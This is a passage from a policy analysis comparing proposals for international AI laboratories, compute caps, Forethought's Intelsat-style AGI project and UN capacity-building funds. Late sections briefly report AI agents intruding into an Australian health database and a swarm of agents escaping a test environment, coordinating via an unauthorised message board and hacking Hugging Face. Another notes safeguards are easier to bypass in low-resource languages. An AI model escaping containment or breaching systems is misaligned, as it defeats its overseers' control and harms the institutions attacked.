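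Further training of those copies would be hard to prevent. By the same rule, adapting the 70-billion-parameter model with another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the limit. A regulator could count the compute already spent on the original model toward the limit, but only if it knew that somebody was adapting the model. So MAGIC could now monopolize only models better than those already in circulation.

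Later proposals have mostly set higher compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points to the EU's AI Act, which applies its stricter rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ FLOP, and to the Biden administration's 2023 order, which required reports from 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither bans a model merely for reaching its threshold. Forethought, a research organisation that published its own plan for an international project in 2026, would require permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit.

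Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, the consortium would lower the threshold over time. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold per year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in late 2023 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² by late 2026 just to keep out models of the same ability. The report estimates that improvements made after training add another factor of about three per year. To account for both, the consortium would have to cut the limit roughly tenfold every year, to about 10²¹ FLOP after three years.

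Miotti's companion text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already has a threshold that low, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep a thousand chips busy for 29 days, and an inspector would have a fair chance of finding it. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would need only one chip for the same time, so members would have to supervise individual machines in universities and small firms. It would then be hard to keep the promise that the ban would leave nearly all AI development alone.

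Each cut to the compute threshold would also outlaw work that was legal the year before. *Taking control* proposes that signatories meet at least once a year to discuss changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who recommend revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is very fast for a treaty body. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute threshold may become unworkable if advanced models get small and cheap enough. A lower threshold would also miss the growing share of a model's ability that comes from letting it work longer on each problem after training.

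### Joint laboratories defined by risk

Miotti returned to the idea in 2024 with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Their plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with national laws and other measures meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. It then adds international institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. The last phase is about building powerful AI that people can control.

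*A Narrow Path* relies less on a single numerical threshold than MAGIC does. It would license models above a certain size, but it would also prohibit some kinds of system, such as AIs that substantially improve other AIs and AIs that can escape their operators' control. These bans address the danger more directly but are harder to define. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that the ban on AIs improving other AIs was defined so broadly that it would cover nearly everything useful, including ChatGPT. Another argued that monitoring large data centres would not stop algorithms from improving, which is also the weak point of MAGIC's threshold.

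The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), sorts AI into four levels of risk instead of setting a numerical threshold. Low-risk AI needs no international rules. Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI. Nobody, including that laboratory, may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards exist.

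A limit based on risk stays valid when training becomes more efficient. But someone has to judge the risk before the model exists, and even finished models are hard to judge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the British government's AI safety institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Regulators can estimate compute in advance, which is why so many proposals use it despite its faults.

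CIGI's plan divides responsibilities better than MAGIC does. A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes, leaving the laboratory to do research. MAGIC would both do the research and set the threshold below which everyone else may work. If it lowered that threshold, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was responding to a danger or protecting its own position.

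*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) develops CIGI's laboratory proposal in more detail. It compares the laboratory with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project" and considers how it would keep sensitive research from leaking and respond if advanced AI threatened global security. The paper bases the laboratory's governance and operating rules on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. Their controlled entry, drills and strict procedures make them a sensible model for containment, although a thief could copy a model's weights over a network, which is impossible with a virus sample. They are less useful as a model for sharing, because they exist in many countries, mostly under national control, and have never had to divide a valuable product among a hundred governments.

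### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) provides much of the detail that MAGIC leaves out, including a draft treaty. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would start with a small membership under American leadership.

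The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later. Forethought calls this selection unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI.

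The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, so those companies would presumably pick the researchers. MAGIC would begin by going back to GPT-4 and making it safe. Forethought wants training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. AGI would then arrive sooner, which Forethought accepts because a large lead would let the project slow down or pause at the most dangerous moments, provided it was willing to.

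| | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Possibly the United States and China, with an initial coalition | The United States and eight other democracies |
| Votes | No voting rule | In proportion to shares; 52% for the United States |
| Model weights | Kept at a highly secure site | Encrypted and split among the founders, if technically feasible |
| Other members | Vetted results and a share of the gains | Profits and votes in proportion to investment (no votes for companies); the right to buy advanced chips |
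| Non-members | No advanced chips; possibly sanctions | Some profits and paid hosted access if they follow the rules; exclusion from AI-related trade if not |
| Outside training | None above 10²⁴ FLOP | None above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission |

#### Votes and weights

The eight smaller founders would hold 15% of the shares between them. Later members could buy another 23%, and the remaining 10% would belong to all countries in good standing. Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could make these alone and could never be overruled, because all the other members together would hold only 48%. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

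The founders' separate consent is the more important of these two checks, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the vote. Companies may buy shares, but without votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the count included only the other shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could make even the major decisions by itself. A clause restoring the founders' consent would easily fix this.

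Forethought's proposal supplements voting with safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

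Encrypting the weights would protect a stored model better than a running one. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, so once the founders had agreed to switch it on, the host government would have a usable copy within reach. Special hardware could keep the weights encrypted against the host, but it would have to withstand attacks by a superpower with physical access to the machines. The kill switches have a similar weakness, because a government about to take over a data centre would disconnect them first. An American takeover would probably be slower and more visible than in a national project, which is an advantage, but the other founders could not count on preventing it.

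#### What countries outside the project would get

A non-member country stays in good standing if it verifiably trains nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and does not attack members. It can then trade in AI products and buy hosted access to the models the project chooses to offer, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It also receives part of the 10% of shares set aside for non-members in good standing. Forethought would divide half of that 10% equally among these countries and half by population.

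If 190 countries qualified, a country with 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, would get roughly 0.03% of the profits from the equal half and 0.05% from the other half. This could be a lot of money if AGI does most of the world's work. Forethought's plan is more generous to outsiders than MAGIC because the country would receive this money without having to invest or win a place in the research. But it would have no vote in the project, and the members would decide whether it was still in good standing.

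### Objections to a monopoly

The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. That includes an international laboratory, so it is odd to exempt one. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would proceed in small steps and stop whenever it could not prove the next one safe. This puts great trust in an institution whose staff, budget and prestige would depend on continuing. Bilge's earlier draft treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* also covers, is stricter. It reserves models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbids everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. CIGI's ban on extreme-risk AI has the same purpose. The MAGIC proposal would be more convincing if it set a similar limit on its own laboratory.

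#### Concentrated power

Whoever controlled the only AGI in the world might be able to dominate everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad membership to address this risk, and Miotti proposes "democratic oversight", but neither paper provides a voting rule, a court or a way to remove the people in charge. Having many countries sign a treaty does little to restrain a director who controls the machines.

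Forethought takes the danger more seriously and lists it among its main doubts about its own plan. It concedes that an international project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would, but less than an American government project would. It considers the second comparison more relevant if governments are going to take over anyway. It argues that members of a coalition will insist on checks because they fear one another, and that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. The draft treaty would also allow rules against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. Even so, a project in which one member has 52% of the votes and half the computers depends heavily on that member's domestic politics.

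*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further and proposes giving every participating state the means to halt the joint project. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, and states could stop dangerous work there through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening on their own. That would make a takeover by the organisation much harder, but it would also let a single government cause a crisis by acting on a false alarm.

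#### A single point of failure

A single facility could be robbed or could pursue the wrong approach. Hausenloy and colleagues largely concede the second objection. They agree that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, even though this would somewhat reduce security and control.

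Supporters of a single project have the stronger argument on theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop states from stealing model weights without government help. Several companies now hold models of similar ability, and a thief needs to break into only the least secure of these companies. A single site protected by many governments would be harder to steal from, although a successful theft would give the thief everything.

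#### The exclusion of China

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would not accept Chinese membership. China could join later, and Forethought also leaves out Taiwan to make that more likely. It admits that its project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that this could lead to a race or a conflict. Forethought still prefers a US-led project because it considers this unusually feasible for an international AGI project and much less likely to end in catastrophe than a project run by the United States alone.

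Without China, the project would not be a monopoly. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and its own developers, and a ban agreed among nine allies would not bind it. Forethought's answer is to offer benefits to countries in good standing. To receive them, China would have to stop training at the frontier, and in return it would get a small share of the profits and access to models that the United States largely controls. A smaller country might well accept those terms, but they would make China dependent on its main rival.

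*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the two countries should jointly back the world's best AI laboratory from the start, because a race would serve neither of them. The MAGIC proposal also names both as possible leaders. Including China would remove the most capable outsider, but each country would still have to believe that the other had no second laboratory at home. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a weapons programme of about 40,000 people, whose true size Western intelligence services learned only from defectors.

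## The United Nations proposals: a capacity network and a global fund

The United Nations has proposed a network of centres that would lend out computers, data and trainers, and a fund that would help pay for them. These proposals are aimed at countries that can make little use of AI of any kind, whereas the European laboratory, MAGIC and Forethought's project focus on how many countries can safely share in the most capable models. The network and fund would help many more countries adapt and run smaller models, but would not give any country a frontier model or a vote on how others build one.

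Both proposals come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of nearly 40 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 2024 report made seven recommendations, including the network (the fourth) and the fund (the fifth). The other five were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

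The Advisory Body used the term "AI enablers" for what a country needs to use AI, chiefly skills, compute and data. It wanted to supply them together, because a computer is useless to people who have no data or training. A survey for its report asked some 70 experts to rate 13 reasons why poorer countries find it harder to benefit from AI. Poor infrastructure and lack of compute ranked first, followed by the difficulty of training and keeping specialists. Lack of access to existing models ranked eighth. The survey was small and dates from August 2024, when the best models were far less capable than they are now and a country lost less by not having access to them. But its results fit the Advisory Body's decision to concentrate on computers, data and training.

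### The capacity development network

The network would link centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would help researchers and social entrepreneurs (people who start ventures for a public purpose) apply AI to local problems. They would also teach public officials to govern AI, run online courses and send promising people on fellowships to universities and technology companies. The Advisory Body thought existing initiatives, such as the Swiss-led network ICAIN, could help start the network.

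Suppose agricultural researchers in Malawi want a model that can advise farmers in Chichewa, but their university has no AI chips. Under the network's protocols, they could use a computer at a centre in another country, perhaps with help from a trainer the network provides. They could fine-tune an openly available model on Chichewa text and local crop data, then test it in a sandbox, a controlled setting where its mistakes do no harm.

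The Advisory Body called this a "distributed-CERN". Countries would pool resources, as they do at CERN, but not at a single site. The network would encourage national centres to grow, and the Advisory Body explicitly did not want it to concentrate hardware, talent and data. Hoos and Irgens count such concentration among the reasons for CERN's success, but they are discussing a laboratory that does leading research. The network would mainly spread skills that already exist elsewhere, so it makes sense to have a centre in Dakar as well as one in Geneva.

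The network's compute would come partly from time-sharing. Expensive computers often stand idle for part of the day and are soon out of date, so it is wasteful not to lend out the spare hours. The Advisory Body acknowledged that hardware at different centres may be incompatible and that urgent jobs, such as weather forecasts, must keep their priority. Even better scheduling cannot combine spare hours at five distant centres into one big machine, because chips that are training one large model must exchange results constantly. The spare hours are useful for many small jobs, each of which can run wherever there is room. Many existing scientific supercomputers also lack the chips that AI needs, so the network would have to buy hardware as well as borrow it.

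### The global fund for AI

The fund would collect money and in-kind donations, such as computing time, from governments, companies and foundations. It would distribute some of these resources through the network, where developers from countries without enough compute, or the means to buy it, could use shared machines to train and fine-tune models. The fund could also pay for testing tools, data sets that companies have no commercial reason to assemble, and a public repository of models and data.

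The Advisory Body said "a relatively modest fund" could build a minimum of shared compute for training small and medium-sized models. Users would book it by the hour or day and pay "reasonable" fees towards maintenance and running costs. Fees would discourage people from reserving machines they don't need, and would keep a centre open after the first grant ran out. But nobody has proposed a rate, and a fee that seems reasonable to a start-up in Nairobi might exclude a university department in Malawi.

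The fund's stated aim is "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Advisory Body said it did not intend to guarantee compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. It mentioned powerful market forces and geopolitical rivalry, and added that more compute may not always be the answer. This limited aim makes the fund far cheaper than a frontier laboratory and much less alarming to the states that lead in AI. But the fund could achieve its aim while the divide grew, for example if every country became able to fine-tune a small model while the leading companies' models became a hundred times more useful.

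The Advisory Body also hoped that working together on AI would build habits of cooperation between rival states, and that countries with different regulations would develop common templates for handling data and models. These hopes are hard to test, but they are a reason to run one global fund instead of leaving each donor to support its own allies.

Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have members on the fund's board, and scientists would advise it. The Advisory Body named CERN, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as institutions to learn from. It did not allocate seats or votes, or explain how the board would choose between applicants.

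### The Secretary-General's plan

The UN General Assembly took up the idea in September 2024, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. It asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, but it did not create the fund. António Guterres, then Secretary-General, responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

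Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, numbered from 0 to 4.

| Tier | Typical situation | Main step to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No national AI strategy, or no plan for carrying it out; unreliable internet and electricity; very few specialists | A minimum of compute, data and skills, and a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic compute at universities or in government; trials in health, education and farming | More compute; uses that prove their value in a few priority sectors |
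| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters; first start-ups | Larger infrastructure; money for companies to start and grow |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in public services and business; national computing platforms | The capacity to train large models; advanced hardware and frontier research |
| 4: AI developers | Builds its own foundation models and does leading research | None |

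The fund would give priority to countries in tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Private investors seldom lend to these countries because they expect too little return for the risk. Countries in the middle tiers could combine funding from philanthropies, development banks and private partners, and those in tier 4 can mostly raise money from investors.

Guterres therefore chose countries by need, unlike the proposals for laboratories and AGI projects. Petropoulos and colleagues would admit democratic states that can pay, and Forethought would begin with American allies and chip-making countries. A poor autocracy would meet neither set of criteria but might be among the first to receive UN support. However, Guterres did not assign countries to tiers, and his descriptions of the tiers are open to interpretation, so a government hoping for a grant would have a reason to argue that it belonged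 in tier 0.

For tier 0 he defined a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which consists of some skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and participation in international cooperation. A country with this capacity could try out AI in its public services, write informed laws and negotiate effectively about AI. A small amount of local compute, supplemented by cloud services, might be enough at first. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

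#### Who would decide, and on what terms

A steering committee, including donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries, would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it would close once it had met its goals.

This arrangement favours donors more than the board that the Advisory Body had in mind, on which civil society would have sat alongside governments and companies. Guterres wanted the advisory group to work without "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but he also hoped to attract technology companies as donors, and donors sit on the committee that makes the decisions. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* urges the UN to design any such fund to prevent conflicts of interest.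 A simple rule, which the plan lacks, would keep a company out of any decision about buying compute that it sells.

Some of the grants would depend on performance, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays out as a country reaches agreed targets and shows that it has used the money properly. For AI, the targets might include writing a national strategy or training a certain number of specialists. Such payments discourage waste, but they are hardest on the countries with the weakest administration, those in tier 0. Guterres seems to have recognized this, since he also proposed ordinary grants for tier 0 countries, which would let them plan further ahead. A harder problem is that a strategy and a count of trainees are easy to produce and may change very little. Nobody can measure a country's capacity to use AI as well as doctors can count malaria cases.

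#### Where the money would come from

Guterres asked for an initial $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions. Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. He also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion this way, the platforms would have to apply the higher rate to $6 trillion of transactions, or the lower rate to $30 trillion. He cited as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, the donations would take more than seven years to reach $1 billion.

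The United Nations report's other suggestions include bonds that investors would buy now and donor governments would repay over many years. Gavi raised money for vaccines this way and nearly doubled its funding in the first five years. Creditor countries could also cancel a debt if the debtor spent the same amount on AI capacity. This would provide money quickly, but it would tie a poor government's debt relief to AI when the government might need clinics more.

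Companies could give compute credits or training instead of money, and a matching service would direct these gifts to countries that had asked for them. Guterres suggested that companies could provide some services at or below market rates, or at cost, in return for access to new markets and talent. A ministry that built its systems on a year of free credits might then have to pay full price.

### What the money would buy

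The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed countries, the landlocked developing countries or the small island developing states. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would receive:

$1 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $11 million

$3 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $33 million

The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million, more than twice even the larger share, on one three-month training run for a language model.

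The sum is only an illustration. The United Nations report names no recipients and says the money would help "a cohort of countries", not all 92 at once. If each recipient got $70 million, $1 billion would be enough for 14 countries and $3 billion for 42. The group of 92 is also an imperfect guide to need, because it includes Kazakhstan, which is landlocked but fairly prosperous, and leaves out Nigeria and Kenya, which have coasts and are not on the UN's list of least developed countries. An equal split does have some basis, because Guterres expected the minimum capacity to be about the same size in every country at first. Ethiopia, with more than 100 million people, would therefore start with about as much as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000.

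The comparison with the training run somewhat understates what the fund could do. The company rented its chips, and the Advisory Body noted that owning them would have cost many times less. That difference is an argument for shared hardware. Also, nobody proposed that each recipient train a large model from scratch.

Still, the amounts are small. Guterres had in mind a period of two to four years, so a country's share would be between $3 million and $16 million a year to cover staff, data, electricity and compute. At the price Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European laboratory, about €65,000 per superchip, $33 million would buy between 400 and 500 superchips if the country bought nothing else, compared with the 200,000 the laboratory would have.

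Larger sums have been announced elsewhere. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, and the EU announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing from recent announcements, and a global fund would make the most difference to them.

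### Whether smaller models are enough

The case for a low floor became stronger in November 2026, when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a brief concluding that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel described three options: using existing AI systems, running or adapting open models, and building one's own. It said a country should choose according to the problem, its resources and its priorities. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that AI applications built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

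A calculation with figures from the discussion of MAGIC's compute limit supports the panel on cost. Adapting an open model of 70 billion parameters with a billion tokens of local text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On one H100 chip, at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the job takes

4.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. In practice the model is too large for one chip's memory, but 32 chips could do the same work in about nine hours. A centre with a few hundred chips could serve a great many such projects in a year. It would probably run short of good local data and skilled people long before it ran short of compute. The panel came to a similar view of data, which in its judgment has the highest reuse value of any investment and currently attracts the least.

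The adapted model would still be based on one that someone else developed. In his financing report, Guterres warned that countries without AI capacity might become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere. A country that fine-tunes an open model can keep it, but it depends on a foreign company to release the next one, and Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop such releases. The fund could not solve this problem because it would be too small to replace even one of the leading developers.

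The panel's remark that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by taking the smaller route is less convincing. They can avoid the risks of running a frontier model themselves, but not the risks from models that others run. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's AI agents had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A health ministry that uses only a small local model is just as exposed to such an intrusion, and perhaps more so if it lacks the best defensive tools.

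### Safety and misuse

Both UN reports treat safety mainly as a matter of good engineering. The Advisory Body wanted risk assessment and safety testing built into the network's shared infrastructure. The fund could add a "governance stack", a common set of tools for security and safety tests, so that small teams would not have to build their own. This would help honest developers. For example, a clinic might learn, before any patient was harmed, that its diagnostic model fails on darker skin.

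It would not stop someone who meant to do harm, because that person would not want to pass the test. Neither report proposes checking who the users are or reviewing what they do with the compute. The Advisory Body intended the machines for local projects in the public interest, and Guterres wanted donated resources to fit national strategies and "shared normative commitments". These phrases describe the intended users but do not make anyone responsible for turning others away. A group could book time for a farming model and use the time to strip the safeguards from an open model. The proposed monitoring would measure the projects' effects on development, and the technical panels would assess proposals for funding, not individual users of a machine.

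The omission is less serious here than it would be at a frontier laboratory, because the network would mostly provide open models, which a malicious user can already download, and amounts of compute that anyone can rent from a commercial cloud. If donors began to contribute hosted access to frontier models, the UN centres would be providing much more dangerous capabilities and would need to vet their users.

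Misuse by governments is a more immediate concern, because they would be the main recipients. The same skills and data that help a state find sick people can help it find dissidents. The United Nations report refers repeatedly to human rights, but it suggests tying payments to milestones such as strategies, compute and trained staff. It proposes no rule for suspending a country that uses its new capacity for repression. Selecting countries by need makes the problem harder to address, because the neediest governments are not always the most trustworthy.

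Language poses a further problem for the network's own projects. UNIN reports the panel's finding that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little data, and these are the languages in which the network would want models to work. The panel advises writing tests with native speakers, and the fund's testing tools could include these tests at little cost.

#### The stronger agency that the Advisory Body put off

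The Advisory Body considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet. In its view, nobody had yet made the case for it, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Such an agency might one day set safety standards, investigate reports of misuse and promote peaceful uses of AI, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency offers help with nuclear power in return for inspections. Under this stronger regime, states might also formally commit to pooling resources for AI research, as CERN's members do.

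The Advisory Body suggested conditions under which governments might reconsider, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It also admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. For the time being, it proposed that experts monitor for such threats.

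By September 2026, the UN panel had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. This is at least evidence that the first of the Advisory Body's conditions has been met, but it has not led to an agency. When the Security Council discussed frontier AI that month, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An agency with enforcement powers could do little about frontier models without the cooperation of the United States, where most of them are made.

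### What exists in late 2026

The General Assembly has acted on the parts of the Advisory Body's plan that produce reports and meetings. In August 2025 it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up both the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Dialogue partly addresses the complaint that 118 countries had no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN, but it doesn't provide them with compute.

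The network now exists as well, although it is young. Its founders launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026 under the name Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. One of them, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, or CGAIG, puts its size at nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. Institutions from 12 countries signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony, together with the African Union. The 12 were Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam. (Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) has all 19 signing at the launch, but CGAIG's list is more specific.)

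Several founders claim a leading part in the network. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) credits its own centre along with institutions from Senegal and India, and says the centre led the planning of an interim secretariat and the drafting of rules. The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces the network to two Saudi bodies and Kenya. This competition is a good sign in one respect, because governments don't usually seek credit for something they think worthless. China's government has promised to help the network expand, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but none of its institutions signed.

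For now, the network plans mostly to support teaching. Its members intend to develop a joint curriculum, promote open computing and data, and exchange knowledge. The founders' accounts of the launch do not mention an amount of compute, a booking system or rules for outside researchers. The Malawian team in the example above might find a course through the network, but it would not yet know where to apply for computing time.

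The fund has made less progress. The UN's page on the Compact's financing request, *Objective 5.9*, lists a single milestone, submitting Guterres's report, and marks it as completed. It mentions no decision to create the fund and no money for it. In February 2026, Guterres was still asking for the fund at the AI summit in New Delhi, now with a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026) reported that he told the summit a few countries or billionaires must not decide the future of AI. In the text of the speech published by the United Nations, he called the $3 billion less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He also said the General Assembly had encouraged the fund, which is a generous description of its request for options.

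The UN would also need staff to prepare the fund. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies leads this work and supports the panel and the Dialogue. When Tech Policy Press described the office, it had secured only a handful of posts and itself relied heavily on voluntary money. The Advisory Body had hoped the fund would support its first projects within six months of being set up.

AI gets plenty of political attention at the UN, but agreement is harder to find. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. On 25 November a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The objectors included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan,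 which would be natural donors to a fund. The vote is weak evidence of how these governments would treat a request for money, because the draft was about the panel and the Dialogue, not the fund, and some of the objections were procedural. Zambia's reason for abstaining is more relevant to the fund. It pointed out that nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue, even though that would cost a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

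The fund is also about to lose its chief advocate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. His successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

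## Sharing models that companies have already built

The UN's fund would be too small to build a frontier model, and a joint laboratory would need years to build one. Companies already have such models, so a country might do better to buy access, negotiate for it or accept a model that someone gives away. This would cost much less than a laboratory and would not require anyone to stop their research. But a company and its government can usually withdraw access they have sold, as the United States showed in June 2026.

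### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues proposed the most developed version of this approach, the Frontier AI Collaborative, in a 2023 paper. It would be a partnership of governments and private organisations that pools money from member states and development programmes. It would then contract with leading developers for access to their models or pay them to adapt the technology to neglected needs. It might also develop its own systems. Four of the paper's eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be natural suppliers.

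One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in poor countries. Gavi also makes advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. These give companies a reason to work on diseases whose sufferers cannot pay. The Collaborative could do the same for AI, for example by promising to buy a medical assistant that works well in Hausa if a company built one that passed the tests.

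Ho and colleagues see three reasons why the market may not do this unaided:

- Companies may build models that do not suit the languages, values or conditions of poorer societies.
- They may charge more than those societies can afford.
- They may restrict access to protect their secrets, which rules out useful applications that need deeper access.

A large buyer could do something about the first two. It would have less success with the third, because the secrets are probably worth more to a company than any contract a development agency could offer.

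Models also differ from vaccines in ways that weaken the buyer's position. A vaccinated child stays protected after the contract ends, but a clinic that relies on a hosted model loses access when the account closes. Several manufacturers can often make the same vaccine, whereas frontier models have few sellers.

#### Access as a reward

The Collaborative would have a second purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative. It could offer membership, including access to safe models, to states that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. A coalition with good technology of its own might also make a race between the great powers less intense, because falling behind would harm a state less. The Collaborative's experts could study dangerous capabilities early and use the models to protect against threats, for example by repairing security flaws in power grids or detecting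 disinformation campaigns.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on AI governance, similarly suggests that the US government could offer other states monitored access to private frontier models to bring them into a coalition on safe AI development. The post distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Monitored access shares benefits, since the recipient gets answers from the model but no control over it.

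The two purposes call for different members. A body meant to help underserved people would start with countries like Malawi, while one that offers access in exchange for restraint would start with states that could otherwise build or misuse dangerous systems. The second body would also have to deny access to states that refuse its terms. If one body ran both programmes, patients in a poor country could lose a medical tool because their government had rejected a treaty on military AI. Ho and colleagues accept some exclusion, mainly to keep dangerous technology from spreading, and suggest that membership might require joining a safety regime.

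#### Doubts about the benefit to poor countries

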